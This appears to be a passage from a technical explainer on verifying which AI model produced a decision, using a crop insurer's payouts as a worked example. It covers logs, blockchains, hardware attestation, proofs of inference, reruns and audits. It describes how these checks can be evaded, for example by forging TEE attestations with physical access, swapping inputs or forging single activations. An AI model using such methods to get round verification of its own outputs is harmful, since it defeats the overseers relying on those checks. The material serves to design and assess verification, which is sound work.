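A public blockchain can replace the witnesses, because everyone who reads it sees the same history. The insurer would write its latest root into a transaction each night, and the farmer and the reinsurer would both check their proofs against that root. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies this idea to the public log behind Sigstore, a free signing service that some model publishers use.

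Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, goes further and puts the decisions themselves on a blockchain. Wang's system screens company payments for fraud. A model gives each payment a fraud score, and a smart contract records the score, the details of the request and the five factors that influenced the score most. The contract releases the money only after managers and finance staff have recorded their approval on the blockchain too.

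Wang simulated a finance manager who approves five fraudulent payments totaling $50,000 after the model flags all of them. In an ordinary system, the manager deletes the warnings, and auditors who arrive six months later find only approvals. On the blockchain, the warnings remain, along with evidence that one person approved all five payments within ten minutes.

The cost depends heavily on the network. Wang estimates $56.33 per payment on Ethereum, but $0.002 to $0.008 on Polygon, a network linked to it. At those rates, recording each of the insurer's 10,000 decisions in this way would cost about $563,000 on Ethereum and $20 to $80 on Polygon. Publishing only a nightly root for 200 nights would cost at most $1.60 on Polygon, even if each root cost as much as one of Wang's payments. Polygon's fees fluctuate, and at their peak in January 2026 a payment would have cost $0.10.

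| | Nightly root on a public blockchain | Log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually under $0.01 per root on Polygon | Free, or the cost of running a small server |
| Delay | 3 to 5 seconds on Polygon | Under a second |
| Privacy | Only the root is public | Witnesses see only the root |
| Who could approve two histories | A large share of the computers that run the blockchain | The insurer and enough of the witnesses |

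If the insurer followed Wang's full design on a public network, anyone could read the details of every claim, and nobody could delete them.

Wang argues for blockchains because the operator of an ordinary append-only log is the party that auditors distrust, and that operator can delay or omit entries. A blockchain spreads control over many independent computers. This is a strong argument against a log that only its owner checks, but a much weaker one against a log with independent witnesses, who also prevent later changes. Neither a blockchain nor a witnessed log forces the insurer to submit a decision.

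Unlike witnesses, Wang's smart contract holds back payments in digital currency until it has recorded the score and the approvals. If the insurer pays farmers by bank transfer, it can bypass the contract unless the bank agrees to wait for it. The other good argument for a blockchain is that large public networks already exist, whereas the insurer would have to recruit its witnesses.

Organisations that don't trust one another can also run a blockchain together. *BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for inspections of aircraft engine blades, in which the members are the manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance company and the regulator. An AI model looks for dents, nicks, scratches and corrosion in a photograph of the blade. The photograph, about 2 MB, goes into separate storage, while the blockchain keeps the photograph's hash and about half a kilobyte of findings.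 At least three of the four members must sign each record. In a test, the system detected an altered photograph in about 18 milliseconds.

Hafez and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds for each new record, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for an ordinary database on the same computer. Their system handled 26 operations a minute and the database handled 3,617. These figures probably exaggerate how much shared control slows recording. At 2.1 seconds each, at most 29 operations can run one after another in a minute, and Hafez and colleagues cite another aircraft-parts system on the same blockchain software that exceeded 2,000 transactions a second. But all four members' machines ran on a single computer, so the test left out the delays of a real network. Even at 26 operations a minute, the insurer could record its whole season in under seven hours.

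Such a design requires shared control. Wang advises against private blockchains, in which one organisation runs every computer, because the administrator can rewrite the records, as in an ordinary database.

### Results falsified before they reach the log

All these methods protect a record only from the moment it enters the log. Before that, the insurer could replace M's estimate of €3,200 with €800 and log the lower figure. The log still makes this fraud harder, because the insurer has to falsify the estimate before it knows which claims an auditor will question.

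Wang concedes that a blockchain "does not guarantee that the prediction was honestly computed". In Wang's system the model runs on an ordinary server, and an attacker who controls that server can submit a low fraud score for a payment that the model flagged. Wang suggests attaching the model's hash to every result, but a compromised server could attach the right hash while running another model. Wang also suggests running the model on three independent servers and accepting a score only if two agree. This would defeat an attacker who controls one server, but it would not have helped with Station 7, because all three servers would have received the same −3.5 °C.

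BladeChain has a similar gap. A single program passes the photograph to the AI model and then submits the findings. The members' computers check that the blade was due for inspection, but they don't run the model, so an invented result can still receive three valid signatures. Hafez and colleagues say their design doesn't cover attacks on the AI model or collusion among a majority of members. BladeChain also records the model's name and version but not a hash of its files, so even an accurate record may not identify the system that inspected the blade.

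The grant-evaluation design comes closest to closing the gap. Its model runs in a trusted execution environment, which hashes and signs the scores before any other software can access them. The scores then go into a log like those of Certificate Transparency. However, the agency's ordinary software still receives and hashes each application first, so an attacker who controls that software could swap the file before it reaches the protected hardware. The design's performance has not yet been measured. Kemal Bicakci, who proposed it, expects the hardware to slow the model down and advises agencies to test by how much on their own systems.

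## Using secure hardware to attest which model ran

The log shows that the insurer recorded a payment of €3,200 on the Station 7 claim, but not that model version M calculated that figure. To confirm the model version, the verifier needs an attestation from the machine that ran the model. Remote attestation is the process of obtaining and checking an attestation from a distance.

### How a verifier checks an attestation

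Suppose the insurer runs M on a server with Intel's TDX, a technology that turns a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) into a trusted execution environment (TEE). A regulator could check it in five steps:

1. The regulator sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, which is the first program to run, and keeps the hash where other software cannot overwrite it. It also keeps hashes of the software that starts next, including the operating system.
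3. A program in the virtual machine loads M's weights into protected memory and hashes them.
4. The processor signs all these hashes and the nonce with a secret key that Intel has certified.
5. The regulator checks that Intel certified the key and has not revoked it, that the nonce is the right one, and that the hashes match the manifest.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) write the basic form of the attestation σ as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce). The nonce stops the insurer from reusing an attestation from a day when it was running M. If the insurer has loaded a cheaper model, the hash from step 3 won't match the 9f2c41ab listed in the manifest.

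The processor doesn't hash the weights, so the regulator depends on the program that does. That program could be written to hash M and then run a different model. To rule this out, the regulator has to read the program's source code, compile it, and confirm that its measurement matches the one the processor signed. The insurer should show the regulator the source code and add the expected measurement to the manifest.

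Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the regulator needs evidence about those too. Some NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100, have a confidential mode that can provide it. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the checks cover the GPU's driver and firmware, and an NVIDIA service can return a signed result. The checks show that the program on the main processor is working with a genuine GPU in a known state, but they don't identify the model. The hash of the weights still comes from that program. The checks can also fail when nobody has tampered with the machine. Google Cloud lists a known fault that makes GPU attestation report a mismatch until the customer stops the virtual machine completely and starts it again.

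### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running both the audit and the model's later use inside TEEs, so that a provider cannot have one model audited and use another. Their design has three steps:

1. The provider can first prepare a quantized (lower-precision) copy of the model. A TEE makes the copy and attests that it came from the original.
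2. For the audit, the provider sends the model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends a test program and test questions. Both encrypt their files so that only the TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When people use the model, another TEE fetches the attestation from the log, loads the model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

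The preparation step would let outsiders confirm a quantized copy's origin without rebuilding it, which would help with the problem that Liu and Tsai found in published copies. The last step also catches honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
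| Audit verifiability | An approved version of the audit produced the score |
| Confidentiality | The provider's weights and the auditor's questions stay secret |
| Transparency | Anyone can see the hashes of the startup software, model and audit, and how to build the startup software |
| Statelessness | Nothing remains from one user's session when the next begins |
| Output verifiability | Users can check that an answer came from the audited model |

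Confidentiality protects both the provider's property and the audit, because a provider that saw the audit questions could train the model to answer them. The design does not stop users from extracting information about the model by asking it many questions.

The threat model includes attackers who intercept, alter or forge messages on the network. It also includes people who control the server or have physical access to it. They might copy its memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, or infer secrets from signals such as timing. The model excludes attacks that only make the service unavailable.

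Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can isolate a program but cannot use a GPU. The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts each for general knowledge (MMLU), summarising text, and responding to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same quantized model on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

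| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the ordinary processor, not the enclave. If M were a model of this size and each claim took 500 tokens, the season's 10,000 claims would cost about $290 in the enclave and $6 on the GPU. Both amounts are very small next to €40 million in payments. Speed would be a bigger problem, because one enclave would need 31 days to do what the GPU does in seven hours.

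The enclave made little difference to the model's accuracy. The gap between 51.4% and 58.9% comes mainly from lower precision and a shorter limit on the text the model could process. This matters because Schnabl and colleagues also propose using the preparation step to audit a small copy and then deploy the full model. The copy may score differently from the full model, even if an attestation proves that it came from that model.

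They expected that a version on confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use. Duddu and He cite more recent benchmarks in which running a model in a TEE with a GPU added less than 7% overhead. Their own tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single H100, so they don't establish the overhead for the largest models, which need many GPUs.

### What an input attestation asserts

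An attestation that M was loaded doesn't show what M received. Duddu and He's system produces three linked attestations, each with a nonce:

| Attestation | What the TEE hashes and signs | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights | This model ran |
| Input | The private input | The computation used exactly this input |
| Inference | The system prompt, the model and input attestations, and the output | This model, given this prompt and input, produced this output |

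The inference attestation contains the model and input attestations, so nobody can replace the model or the input afterwards without invalidating it. The link between a particular input and a particular output also depends on the inference attestation, because the input attestation contains only the input's hash.

The input attestation for the Station 7 claim would cover the signed reading of −3.5 °C and the farmer's photographs. It would be evidence that M used those exact bytes, but not that the reading was true.

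Input attestations do help against an insurer that swaps genuine files before M sees them, a swap that the grant-evaluation design could not prevent. In Duddu and He's design, people encrypt their inputs so that only the TEE can read them, and the TEE hashes the copy in its protected memory. If the weather station and the farmer did this and kept their own hashes, they could later confirm that M had used what they sent.

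Duddu and He also attest to the model that checks each answer for private information and the model that rewrites answers that fail the check. The insurer could do the same for the filter that sends suspicious claims to an employee. A verifier could then tell which model had assessed a claim and whether the claim had gone through the filter.

These attestations take little time. Hashing the weights took about a minute, but the system did this only once, at startup. When several people asked questions about one document, hashing and hardware attestation together added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Duddu and He reduced this about 24-fold by having the TEE create its own signing key. The hardware attests to the key once, and the TEE then signs every answer with it. They can also put a batch of answers in a Merkle tree and attest only to the root.

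### Forged attestations

Relying on an attestation means assuming that nobody has physically interfered with the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed twice that people with physical access to a server can forge attestations. On 30 September they disclosed WireTap, an attack on Intel's older SGX technology. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

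TEE.fail followed on 28 October and affected newer Intel servers, including those with TDX, at about the same cost. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also works against AMD's equivalent technology and can undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

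Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the companies cannot fix the weakness with a software update, so it will last as long as the affected hardware.

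If the insurer keeps the server in its own building, it has both the access and a motive to forge an attestation. It could then tie manifest 8 to any payout it liked, and the regulator's five checks would all pass. The equipment would cost less than a third of the payment on the Station 7 claim. Mathematical proofs of a computation would avoid this dependence on hardware, but they are much slower to produce.

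Several blockchain networks that relied on attestation had allowed anyone with a valid attestation to join. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of these, Secret Network. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

### Establishing who holds the machine

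A verifier who cannot rule out physical interference can still ask who has access to the machine. Intel advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection. Large data centres have substantial protection. The essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's. An intruder would have to bring equipment past all of these and work on a live server unnoticed. A dishonest employee would find it easier, but would probably need help and might leave traces.

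However, an ordinary attestation doesn't show whether the machine is in such a building, because it certifies what code is running but not where (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). The paper uses the term "proof of cloud" for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to an identifiable data-centre provider.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, as a signed statement that a machine with a particular hardware identity belongs to a named owner. The machine includes the same identity in every attestation, so a verifier can match the attestation to the endorsement. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these endorsements.

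The endorsement is only as reliable as whoever signs it. The insurer could truthfully endorse a server in its own basement, but the regulator would learn only that the insurer had ample opportunity to tamper with it. The endorsement is useful when it comes from a hosting company with no stake in the farmers' claims.

An endorsement can also become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the data centre and keep producing valid attestations until the endorsement expires. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement early. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes. They also recommend resetting a machine when its owner changes, which gives it a new identity and makes the old endorsement useless.

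Two other projects don't depend on a single signature from the owner:

- Data Center Execution Assurance, from the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, combines the processor's attestation with evidence from a separate security chip that the infrastructure provider certifies. It can also detect tampering with the software that manages the virtual machines, which Intel's endorsement does not cover, but it takes more work to set up.
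- The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database of machines that its members have checked. zkVerify (2025), a member, reported that the first official ceremony covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. This approach adds independent witnesses, but sending people to check every processor would be impractical for a large cloud.

The insurer could also run each claim with several operators. If one operator forged a result, a single honest one would be enough to reveal the discrepancy, provided that honest machines reliably give the same answer. But each additional operator that receives the farmer's photographs could leak them. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for audits. Running an audit on several kinds of TEE lets people choose which attestation to trust, but one broken TEE can expose the provider's weights or the auditor's questions.

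### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon attest to

The three largest cloud companies sign different things. The table covers Google's machines with Intel TDX, Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the measurements | The processor, with a key that Intel certified | The processor and Microsoft's virtual security chip | Amazon |
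| What the measurements cover | Google's firmware and the customer's startup software | Microsoft's management layer (processor) and the customer's startup software (virtual chip) | The customer's enclave image |
| Evidence that the machine is in the company's cloud | An entry in Google's public registry | A certificate from Microsoft | Amazon's signature |
| What outsiders cannot confirm | What Google's firmware does, since its source code is secret | That the running management layer matches the source code Microsoft published | That Amazon's hardware and isolation software work as it says |

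When the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* now explains how to look up a processor's identity in a new public registry, which gives the machine's location and when Google last issued its attestation certificates. Google also writes the customer's project, zone and virtual-machine number into the attestation, so the insurer can't present one from someone else's virtual machine.

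Flashbots has added the check to its verification software but would prefer Intel's endorsements, because any hosting company could adopt them. According to Google, the verifier downloads the registry entry separately from the attestation, so a regulator who expects to review a claim months later should save the entry with the decision record.

Different parties can sign the evidence even within one company's cloud. On Google's virtual machines with AMD's basic SEV technology, the attestation comes from security software that Google manages, whereas TDX attestations come from the hardware. Microsoft offers a service that checks the hardware evidence for customers. *TEE engineering Part 1* (2024) explains that these customers verify Microsoft's signature on a statement that the TEE is running legitimately in Microsoft's cloud, instead of verifying the TEE directly.

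Amazon's arrangement is the simplest to check, because a single signature covers both the software and the fact that it ran in Amazon's cloud. But a verifier has to trust Amazon for everything. The essay states that Nitro has no memory encryption and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues argue that their prototype resists physical attackers because its memory is fully encrypted. If the essay is right, the prototype fails that part of its threat model. Their design is also compatible with Intel and AMD hardware, but after TEE.fail, moving it there would not solve the problem.

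For a crop insurer, any of the three would be much better than its own building. A cloud company would gain little from falsifying a frost claim and could lose a lot of business if customers discovered that it had tampered with their machines. The arrangement would be less convincing if the cloud company were itself making the deployment claim, for instance about its own AI model.

### Attestation in services already on the market

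Some AI services already give customers attestations. NEAR AI hosts models in TDX virtual machines and has Intel's attestation service check those machines. The company says every verified workload returns a token signed by Intel. It brought in Intel because customers otherwise had to accept an operator's verification of its own machines.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests too demanding for a user's Apple device, makes the check automatic. Apple publishes measurements of the server software in a public log, and the device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed there. The insurer's app could do the same, uploading a farmer's photographs only if the server attested to the current manifest.

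Apple's users still have to trust Apple about the hardware. The company controls how the servers are built, how they are set up and what they run, so it can check for interference at each stage. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that outsiders cannot independently verify those checks.

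## Checking outputs by mathematical proof or by running the model again

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it, but two other checks don't depend on the insurer's hardware. The insurer can attach a mathematical proof that model version M turns the logged input into the logged output, or the verifier can run M again on the logged input and compare the result with the logged output.

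### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the output follows from the input and a committed set of weights, without revealing the weights. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model's architecture is public and only the weights are secret. For the insurer, it would work like this:

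1. The insurer and the regulator write M as arithmetic constraints, which are equations that hold only if every addition and multiplication in M is right.
2. The insurer commits to the weights and adds the commitment to its manifest.
3. For each claim, the insurer runs M and commits to the activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It then computes a proof that the weights, activations, input and output satisfy the constraints.
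4. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up. Suppose one step of M multiplies the activations 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 22. The insurer draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line w(x) = 3 − x gives the two weights at x = 0 and x = 1, and a(x) = 4 + x gives the two activations. Their product is q(x) = 12 − x − x². The insurer sends q to the regulator, who makes two checks:

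- q(0) + q(1) should equal the claimed result, and 12 + 10 is indeed 22.
- At a random point, q should equal w times a. At x = 7, q is −44, and w × a is −4 × 11, which is also −44.

If the insurer claimed 24 instead, it would need a different q to pass the first check. Two different curves of this kind agree at most at two points, so the false one would almost certainly fail at a random point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The regulator can learn w(7) without seeing the weights, because the commitment lets the insurer reveal the line's value at one point and prove it correct.

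A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds of this, because each round halves the number of terms. The proof then moves back through the model, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the input. The insurer can derive the random points by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the regulator can check the proof months later without having taken part.

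Some steps in a model, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are neither additions nor multiplications. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) replaces these steps with tables of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that each result is in the table. The proof hides the weights and activations from the verifier, but whoever runs the model still sees the input. An insurer that used another company's model would therefore have to show that company the farmers' photographs.

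### What proofs cost

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues timed zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, for a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026). zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, come from Solberg's comparison of it with Sable.

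| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One RTX 3090 GPU | 388 s for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 192 processor cores | 148 s for 64 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

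Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took about 1,560 times as long to produce a proof as to produce the answer. They made proving up to 6.8 times faster by splitting the proof into smaller ones that are generated in parallel and linked by shared commitments. For Sable, Solberg reports that the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

As recently as November 2025, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues) called proofs impractical for production, citing an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas one Sable proof covers a whole reply.

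Proofs are still slow without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens a minute on 24 processor threads for a model with only 270 million parameters. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't necessarily speed proofs up. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for the smallest GPT-2 model took 104 seconds with 16-bit weights and 103 seconds with 8-bit weights.

If M were the size of Qwen2.5-32B and each claim took 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove all 10,000 claims for about $640, in 11 days on one GPU. The regulator could check the proofs in a little over two days on one processor core. At about 141 MB each, the proofs would take up 1.4 terabytes. These figures are rough, because M also has to interpret photographs and Sable's test models handle only text.

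The insurer would face two larger problems. First, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. The insurer would reach that number in two seasons. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the reply. It can also check every token, but to a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for zero-knowledge proofs of full replies.

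Second, these systems calculate with whole numbers, while models normally use decimals. The insurer would have to convert M and use the converted version both for real claims and for the auditor's tests. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, but converting two newer models changed their scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 1.6 percentage points.

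### Committing to the activations and opening a few

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper check, which covers only a small random part of the calculation:

1. The prover runs the model, puts all the activations in a Merkle tree, and sends the root and the output to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks a random path through the model. It starts at one neuron in the output layer, moves to a random neuron that feeds into it, and continues back to the input.
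3. For each neuron on the path, the prover reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. Merkle proofs show that these match the commitments.
4. The verifier recalculates each neuron on the path.

The verifier checks that aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. For Llama-2-7B, the prover committed to the activations in 5.8 milliseconds, on the same machine that took 388 seconds with zkLLM. Verification took 12.4 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

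The security of zkLLM depends on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in practice. The method that takes less computation assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations, a property called trace separation. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5% on average. The activations differed in every part of the model, but the average difference was about 20 times as large in the last block of layers as in the first. The verifier therefore follows a whole path, because a single random neuron might come from an early layer, where the two models are hard to tell apart.

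If trace separation holds, the method catches a prover that secretly runs a different model. It gives much weaker protection against one that runs the right model and then forges part of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B, and none of about 3.5 million random paths came close to passing. But they acknowledge that a forger could change only a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that neuron, so a 95% chance of detection would take more than 12,000 paths.

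The insurer has more reason to forge a result than to use a cheaper model. Changing the Station 7 payout from €3,200 to €800 would save €2,400, while a cheaper model might save a few cents. The method also reveals some of the weights with every proof.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines the two approaches. The prover first commits to the calculation and then gives cryptographic proofs for randomly selected layers. The largest model tested was Llama-2-70B, with only one run.

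### Running the model again

A verifier who has the weights and the input can run M again. This is usually faster than the original run because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

Running a model again can give a different answer even when the operator is honest, which makes this check difficult. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different answers, even though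 the model always chose its highest-scoring token.

Most models also add randomness deliberately. A common method adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, determines all these numbers. In Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), the provider and the verifier use the same seed, so if the provider is honest, only rounding can make their results differ. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

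The verifier feeds the provider's text through its own copy of the model and calculates a total for every possible token:

total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature is a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. The verifier then subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the provider's token is the one with the highest total. Suppose M is about to write the damage percentage, and the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "80", 12.29 for "75" and 6.10 for "20". If the insurer logged "75", the difference is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it logged "20", the difference is 6.21, which is hard to explain if the insurer was honest.

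The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold from honest runs on trusted machines. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, which means that a random batch from the quantized model scored as more suspicious than a random honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. If M writes a 300-token explanation for each estimate, one claim may be enough to detect quantization. If it writes only "80% damage, €3,200", the verifier would have to combine dozens of claims.

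Smaller deviations are harder to detect when honest providers use different hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between honest runs on two types of GPU partly hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The insurer must not choose the seed, because it could try several and keep the one that gives the lowest payout. The verifier could supply the seed, or the insurer could set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness. Even then, the insurer could choose the lower figure whenever rounding made two figures equally defensible.

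Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations with its output. This method detects 4-bit quantization from just two tokens, but it cannot show that the model wrote the text. The insurer could write "20% damage, €800" itself, run M over those words and send a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, because M would have been unlikely to generate "20".

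### How many decisions to check

A verifier can rerun the model on a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If a share f of the decisions came from another model and each check is reliable, the chance that n random checks find at least one of those decisions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The number of checks rises quickly if the insurer cheats less often:

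| Decisions from another model, out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Random checks are therefore good at catching an insurer that routinely uses a cheaper model, but bad at catching one that changes a few large payouts. With 300 checks, the chance of examining the Station 7 claim is 3%. If all 300 decisions are correct, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the season's decisions are wrong. That doesn't establish the insurer's statement that M made every decision, but proofs for all 10,000 claims could establish it if the log is complete.

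The regulator itself should choose which claims to check, and only after witnesses have signed the log's final root. Otherwise, the insurer could learn which claims will be checked while it can still change their records.

### Auditing a model that stays secret

A company that sells access to its model usually won't give the weights to an auditor. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits that don't require the auditor to have them. The provider commits to its model in advance, and with every reply it commits to the scores behind each token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity after the reply arrives and demands a proof of how far the committed scores are from those of a high-precision version of the same model. Small distances are normal, but many large ones suggest that the provider ran a different model or used lower precision.

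For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded a chosen limit for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider reduced the precision to 8 bits, and 11% when it substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. Across the models and tasks that Guo and colleagues tested, a single audit detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time. It detected reduced precision only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, because they set the threshold to avoid accusing honest providers.

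An unreliable check requires more audits. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of a dishonest reply has a 1% chance of catching it, only one audit in 1,000 will detect cheating on average. A 95% chance of detection then takes about 3,000 audits, which is practical for a provider with billions of requests. The commitments reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by 1% or less, and only the audited requests need a proof.

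Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money on computing and does so on at least 10% of requests. The insurer could profit from changing far fewer claims. It might also recognise an auditor's invented frost claim, so the regulator would do better to choose from real claims in the log.

The paper describes the method as independent of trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs in a trusted execution environment based on Intel's TDX, so they depend on the hardware that TEE.fail compromised. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this dependence, but Guo and colleagues didn't test them. The prototype's proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference.

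### Accepting results unless someone challenges them

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that accepts each result unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. The operator, meaning the company or person running the model, puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and the output for each result, along with a signed receipt. If someone challenges a result, a committee of verifiers runs the model again in trusted execution environments (TEEs). The operator keeps its deposit only if at least two-thirds of the committee reproduces the original output exactly.

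Checking an output by running the model again requires honest runs to match to the last bit. Alves and colleagues fixed the hardware type, the software versions and the order of additions, and all 10,000 of their test runs on two H100 machines matched. No runs matched between an H100 and the older A100. Their replacement routines for the main calculations ran at 95% to 98% of normal speed. The insurer could rerun the model on its own claims in the same way, but it would have to keep suitable GPUs for as long as anyone might challenge a decision.

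Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it depends on their assumption that honest verifiers control at least two-thirds of the deposits at stake. The operator's deposit must also be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the insurer gained €2,400 by falsifying a payout and someone successfully challenged 3% of such cases, it would need to lose more than €77,600 per successful challenge. A farmer would readily challenge a payment that seemed too low, but an overpayment might go unnoticed outside the insurer because the published files are encrypted.

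Other systems settle disputes without repeating the whole calculation. As Allen and colleagues explain, both sides commit to every intermediate step, and a referee compares their midpoints. If the midpoints match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains, then repeats only that step. A calculation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

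### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Secrecy | What the verifier relies on | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times inference with Sable | FlashProve hides the weights, Sable doesn't | Cryptography and correct proof software | Any departure from the committed model |
| Activation commitments | Milliseconds | Reveals some weights and activations | Different models having different activations | A different model, but rarely a small forgery |
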